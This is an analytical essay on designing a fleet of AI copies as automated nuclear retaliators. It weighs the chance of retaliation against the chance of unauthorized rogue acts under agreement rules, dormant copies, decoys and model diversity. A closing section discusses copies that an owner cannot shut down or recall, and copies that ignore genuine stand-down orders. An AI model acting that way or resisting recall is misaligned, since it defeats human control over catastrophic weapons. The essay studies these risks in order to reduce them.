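Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, estimates the annual chance of a full-scale nuclear war from any cause, not just unauthorized launches, by ruling out rates that seem too high or too low. A rate of 10% looks too high, because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years of mutual deterrence. To him, 0.1% looks too low, because present policies could then continue for about a thousand years before a war. That leaves about 1% a year, or a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%.

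The upper end of this bracket has much better support than the lower end. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, sixty years without one would happen about 55% of the time. At 0.1% a year, it would happen 94% of the time. The absence of a nuclear war therefore favours the lower rate, but by a factor of less than two. Hellman rejects 0.1% based on his judgment of how dangerous past crises were. He reports that most of the roughly 1,000 people he informally polled agreed with him, but their intuitions can't replace the missing data. He also treats the rate as constant, though he acknowledges that it rose and fell sharply.

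In papers from 2008 and 2011, Hellman had recommended a more detailed method, quantitative risk analysis, which breaks a catastrophe into a sequence of events. The early events may be common enough to count even if the full sequence has never occurred. For example, the supersonic airliner Concorde had a perfect passenger safety record until July 2000, when a burst tyre led to a punctured fuel tank, a fire and a fatal crash. Before then, Concorde's tyres had failed more than 30 times as often as those of other jetliners, and six of 57 failures had punctured a tank. By the rule of three, 57 tyre failures without a crash were still consistent with about a 5% chance of a crash per failure.

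The method runs into difficulty at the later links when applied to nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred. With one such crisis in 60 years, Kennedy's upper estimate would give a yearly rate of about 0.8%, and Bundy's would give less than 0.02%. Kennedy may have meant any war, which would explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

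People also disagree about which events belong in the chain. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, called NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983 potentially one of the most dangerous episodes of the Cold War. The Harvard scholar Mark Kramer dismisses that view as a myth. If Able Archer was as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, the estimated rate doubles.

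## Can the trade-off itself be improved?

When copies fail independently and each can act alone, the number of copies determines both probabilities. Three copies give an R of 66% and a U of 0.3% a year, and ten give 97% and 1.0%. No number of copies gives both 97% and 0.3%, so an owner who wants both has to change the trade-off itself, for example by making copies agree before they act, keeping most of them dormant, adding decoys or using copies that differ from one another.

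### Requiring two copies to agree

Suppose no retaliation can happen unless at least two copies concur. The chance of retaliation is then one, minus the chance that no copy works, minus the chance that exactly one does:

R = 1 − (1 − s)^N − Ns(1 − s)^(N−1)

Replacing s with r gives U. The table shows what 20 independent copies achieve as the required number, k, rises. The losses are for the case where A equals B.

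| Copies that must concur (k) | R | U | Expected loss, as a share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 96.5% | 0.0001% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 89.3% | practically zero | 10.7% |

The two-copy rule lowers R by less than a percentage point and cuts U by a factor of about 100. That factor understates the benefit because it counts cases where one copy goes rogue in March and another in October, though their votes wouldn't coincide. If each vote expired after a day, two independent rogue votes would coincide about once in a million years.

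Computer security has the same trade-off. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe how a designer can raise the required majority to keep compromised parties from deciding a vote, or lower it to make sure that the vote reaches a decision. Sah's formula gives the best k for a fleet of fixed size. In the fleet's terms, it is the following quantity, rounded up:

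[ln(B/A) + N ln((1 − r)/(1 − s))] / ln[s(1 − r) / (r(1 − s))]

If A equals B, one copy should be able to act alone in fleets of up to 17, two should have to agree in fleets of 18 to 34, and three in fleets of 35 to 51. For 20 copies, requiring two to agree is best even if A is almost three times B, or B is almost 150 times A. The designer can therefore choose k with a much rougher estimate of the weights than choosing N requires.

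The two-copy rule is more sensitive to s than letting each copy act alone. If s is really 0.1, 20 copies retaliate 61% of the time under the two-copy rule, against 88% if each can act alone. Kouikoglou and Phillis (1993) deal with this kind of uncertainty in *Minimax design of two-state k-out-of-n systems* by choosing the k whose worst case is least bad.

A shared cause limits the benefit because it turns all the copies rogue at once, so together they have every vote they need. With β at 0.9, the two-copy rule cuts U from 0.29% to 0.09%, and U would stay at about 0.09% even if all twenty copies had to agree. Contagion also weakens the rule. If a rogue copy has a 5% chance of persuading each of the other 19, it finds at least one ally 62% of the time, and U falls only from 2.0% to 1.2%.

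Survivors also have to be able to reach each other. If an attack splits the 20 copies into four groups of five that can't reach one another, at least one group still has the two working copies needed to retaliate 92% of the time. With ten isolated pairs, the figure is 61%, and twenty isolated copies can't retaliate. RAND's *Reliable Digital Communications Systems Using Unreliable Network Repeater Nodes* describes a network in which moderate redundancy protects well against the loss of relay centres. The redundancy needed depends mainly on how much damage the designers expect, so the owner again has to guess how strong the attack will be.

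The mechanism that counts the votes can also fail. *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a US military handbook on reliability, warns that this mechanism must be significantly more reliable than the parts it compares.

### Keeping most copies dormant

A stored copy that isn't running can't go rogue by itself. Suppose the owner keeps three copies running and 17 in storage, with an activator that wakes the stored ones after an attack and works 95% of the time. The three running copies retaliate with probability 0.657, and all twenty together would do so with probability 0.999. The activator captures 95% of the difference:

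R = 0.657 + 0.95 × 0.342 = 98.2%

Only the running copies contribute to U, which is about 0.3% before counting false activations. *Reliability Analysis of a 1-out-of-n Cold Standby Redundant System* (2025) treats the same sum as a lower limit for machines with spare parts and a switch that becomes less reliable over time.

Whether this beats an ordinary fleet depends on the weights A and B. When A equals B, the expected loss is 2.1% of B, slightly worse than the 1.9% from 17 running copies, because the activator fails in one attack out of twenty. When A is a hundredth of B, the expected loss is 0.32% of B, half the loss from the best ordinary fleet.

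The 95% figure also assumes that the activator survives an attack far more reliably than a copy. If the activator worked only 30% of the time, R would be 76%. An activator that waits for an order from the capital is useless after a decapitation strike. Letting it decide by itself moves the always/never dilemma from the copies to the activator.

The activator can also fail by acting when it shouldn't. *Evaluation of the Reliability of a Standby Redundancy System Under Real Conditions* notes that the mechanism that detects failures in a standby system can give false positives as well as false negatives. In an example from *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a main unit and its spare each fail 20% of the time. With a perfect switch, the pair fails 4% of the time. That rises to 5.6% if the switch fails to operate 10% of the time, and to 7.2% if it also operates without a command 10% of the time.

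False activation matters more in the fleet because the copies would wake to what looks like evidence of an attack. If every false activation led to an unauthorized act, one every 59 years would raise U back to 2.0%, its level with twenty running copies.

Reliability engineers distinguish cold standby, in which a spare is off, from warm standby, in which it is partly running. *Large-scale benchmarking of multi-objective soft-computing metaheuristics for redundancy allocation* (2025) assumes that cold spares start slowly but can't fail before activation, while warm spares start faster but can fail while they wait. If the 17 waiting copies were kept warm and each had a tenth of the normal rogue probability, U would be 0.47% instead of 0.3%. The increase could be worth accepting if a slow start gave the attacker time for another strike. According to the handbook, a fault in a spare can stay hidden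 until the spare is needed, so the owner would have to test stored copies, and each test would briefly run one.

### Decoys

A decoy draws an attacker's fire but can't retaliate, so it adds nothing to U. In the earlier targeting example, an attacker with 20 shots aims two at each of ten copies, and R, the chance of retaliation, is 34%. If the owner adds ten decoys that the attacker can't tell from copies, each target receives one shot, and R rises to 89% while U stays at 1.0%.

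More decoys help because the attacker runs out of shots. With ten copies hidden among 30 decoys, the chance that none survives is about one in 43,000. The owner could instead arm fewer copies. Four copies among 36 decoys retaliate 98% of the time with a U of 0.4%, while twenty armed copies without decoys retaliate 99% of the time with a U of 2.0%. Decoys are also a safer response to an attacker that adds shots. Against 40 shots, ten copies and 30 decoys still give an R of 89% with a U of 1.0%.

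*False targets efficiency in defense strategy* (Levitin and Hausken, 2009) models a defender who divides a budget between decoys and protecting a single real object, against an attacker who can't tell them apart. Most of the result depends on that last assumption. If the attacker recognized half of the ten decoys, R would fall from 89% to 80%, and if it recognized all of them, R would return to 34%. An attacker may not even need to recognize them. *Is it wise to protect false targets?* (Levitin and Hausken, 2011) shows that when decoys are much easier to destroy than real targets, an attacker can often do better by first eliminating as many decoys as possible with minimal effort and then concentrating on what is left.

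Decoys can raise R while lowering the attacker's estimate of it, and deterrence depends on the estimate. An attacker that counts destroyed decoys as real losses may think it has little retaliation left to fear. The war in Ukraine offers a rough example. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* reports that Russian officials had claimed by May 2025 to have destroyed at least five Ukrainian Patriot air defence systems, and later claimed as many as five more. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and still had some in service. The institute attributes the discrepancy to decoys, although officials may also have exaggerated.

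Decoys work only against an attacker who chooses targets. *False targets vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2009) treats redundancy as a defence against both natural disasters and deliberate attacks, but adds decoys only for deliberate attacks. Decoys also don't help against a software exploit that disables every copy, because it doesn't have to distinguish copies from decoys.

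### Different models and different hosts

If one flaw can disable every copy, making the copies different may help. Suppose the owner replaces twenty identical copies with ten copies each of two models, A and B, and that each model has a 10% chance of falling to an exploit during an attack. How often both fall depends on how similar their weaknesses are. Littlewood and Strigini give the general formula:

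P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

Q_A and Q_B are the models' separate failure probabilities. The covariance is positive if attacks that tend to defeat one model also tend to defeat the other, and negative if each model is strong where the other is weak.

| How the two models' weaknesses are related | Chance that exploits defeat both | R for 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10% | 89.9% |
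| Correlation of 0.8 | 8.2% | 91.6% |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 4.6% | 95.0% |
| Independent | 1% | 98.4% |
| No attack defeats both | 0% | 99.4% |

Measurements of ordinary errors suggest that different models do not err independently. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) asked small language models to choose between a true and a false answer. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of one model and 0.40 between models from different families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although some of the answers may have leaked into the models' training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both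 erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) objects that such findings depend on the baseline, since two models may both fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones without depending on each other in any interesting way. This matters for explaining the correlation, but a fleet can still lose every copy to a hard attack. Littlewood and Strigini's formula already assumes that the two systems fail independently against any particular attack, and the covariance is positive even so if some attacks are harder for both.

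Training for good behaviour may make copies more alike. Begin and colleagues compared versions of one model before and after preference optimization, which trains a model to give answers that people or other models prefer. The error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80. If this extended to unauthorized acts, training copies to obey could lower r while raising β.

More independence can raise or lower U, depending on the rule for acting. If any copy can act alone, a second model adds a second source of rogue acts. With β at 0.9 within each model and no cause common to both, U rises from 0.29% to 0.38%. If two copies must agree before acting, independence lowers U, provided the two must come from different models.

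| What differs | Effect on R | Effect on U if any copy can act | Effect on U if unlike copies must concur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Higher against physical attack | Little | Little |
| Host hardware and software | Higher against flaws in one host | Little | Little |
| Instructions, with the same weights | Little | May rise | May fall |
| Model | Higher against flaws in one model | May rise | Falls if the models' flaws really differ |

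For copies that act alone, running them on different hosts is the most attractive choice, because it makes their survival more independent without changing their shared aims. Giving them different instructions is a poor choice. Begin and colleagues reduced the error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 by giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, but an exploit against the shared weights would presumably still work on all of them.

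Using different models works best with an agreement rule, but two models aren't enough. If one copy of each must agree, an exploit against either model prevents retaliation, and R is only 76%. With three models of seven copies each, where any two models can authorize retaliation, R is 92% and U is about 0.0008%. Twenty identical copies under the two-copy rule, with the same 10% chance of an exploit, have an R of 89% and a U of 0.09%.

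These figures assume that the three models share no cause of failure. If a single cause still accounted for 88% of each copy's rogue probability, as the earlier results of Bhardwaj and colleagues would imply for models from different vendors, U would be about 0.09% again. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between forcing systems to differ and tailoring the differences so that each system covers the others' known weaknesses. They point out that the best pair of defences may not be the two that are best individually. Tailoring requires the designer to know the weaknesses in advance, which is hard when unauthorized acts are too rare to study.

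### When surviving an enemy means surviving the owner

A copy that an enemy can't find, cut off or disable may be equally hard for its owner to shut down or strip of its authority. If so, raising s makes a rogue copy more harmful, and B is no longer fixed.

Suppose B is proportional to s, so that it doubles when s rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and triples when s rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The table gives expected losses as a share of the original B. It assumes that A equals the original B and that the copies are independent and can each act alone.

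| s | 20 copies, B fixed | 20 copies, B proportional to s | Best N | Best N, B fixed | Best N, B proportional to s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 17 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 7 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 2.0% | 5.9% | 3 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Making copies more likely to survive nearly triples the expected loss if the owner keeps all twenty. The owner still gains by using the improvement to cut the number of copies, though much less than if B had stayed fixed. Better survival is therefore useful mainly because it lets the owner field fewer copies.

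If B is proportional to s, improving the copies' survival can't justify a fleet that wasn't justified before. A first copy is worth having only if As exceeds Br, and s cancels from both sides. In the running example, A has to exceed 1/300 of the original B however well the copies survive. If B were fixed, doubling s would halve that threshold.

The proportionality assumption fails if the owner can stop copies in ways the enemy can't. Littlewood and Strigini note that a system's owner may know more about it than an attacker does. Decoys, for example, confuse an enemy but not an owner who knows which targets are real. If the owner could stop nine in ten unauthorized acts before they did harm, whatever s was, B would fall to a tenth of its original value and stay there as s rose.

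The owner's advantage is smaller when copies survive by means that also work against the owner, such as being able to carry on without outside signals. A copy designed to ignore a forged order to stand down may also ignore a genuine one. The owner can also lose the advantage if an enemy learns how to recall the copies, since the enemy could then silence the whole fleet before attacking. For twenty copies with A equal to B, a recall that stops nine in ten unauthorized acts is worth having only if the enemy's chance of capturing it during an attack is below about 1.8%. If A is a hundredth of B, the recall is worth having even if the enemy is certain to capture it, because an unanswered attack then matters much less than a rogue copy.

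### Compared with fielding no retaliators

With no fleet, the loss is A each year and U is zero. Against a fixed threat, a fleet does better than this only if A × R exceeds B × U, so each design is worth having only when A is above a certain minimum.

| Design | R | U | Better than no fleet if A exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies, each able to act alone | 99.9% | 2.0% | B/50 |
| One copy | 30% | 0.1% | B/300 |
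| 3 running, 17 dormant, no false activations | 98.2% | 0.3% | B/330 |
| 20 copies, two must concur, β = 0.9 | 99.2% | 0.09% | B/1,100 |
| 20 copies, two must concur, independent | 99.2% | 0.02% | B/5,300 |

In the targeting example, ten decoys lower the minimum for ten armed copies from B/34 to B/90.

Requiring copies to agree improves the trade-off by far the most, even with a strong shared cause. If A is a hundredth of B, the yearly loss is 1.00% of B with no fleet and 0.10% with twenty copies under the two-copy rule and β at 0.9. Only the second figure depends on r, which testing can hardly establish. If r is ten times higher than the designer thinks, the loss with the fleet is 0.93%, almost as high as with no fleet.

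The comparison also depends on how harm grows with the number of rogue copies. Under the two-copy rule, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, which makes all twenty copies go rogue at once. If each copy did harm B, the expected loss from the fleet would be about 1.8% of B a year, and having no retaliators would be better even if the designer had r exactly right.
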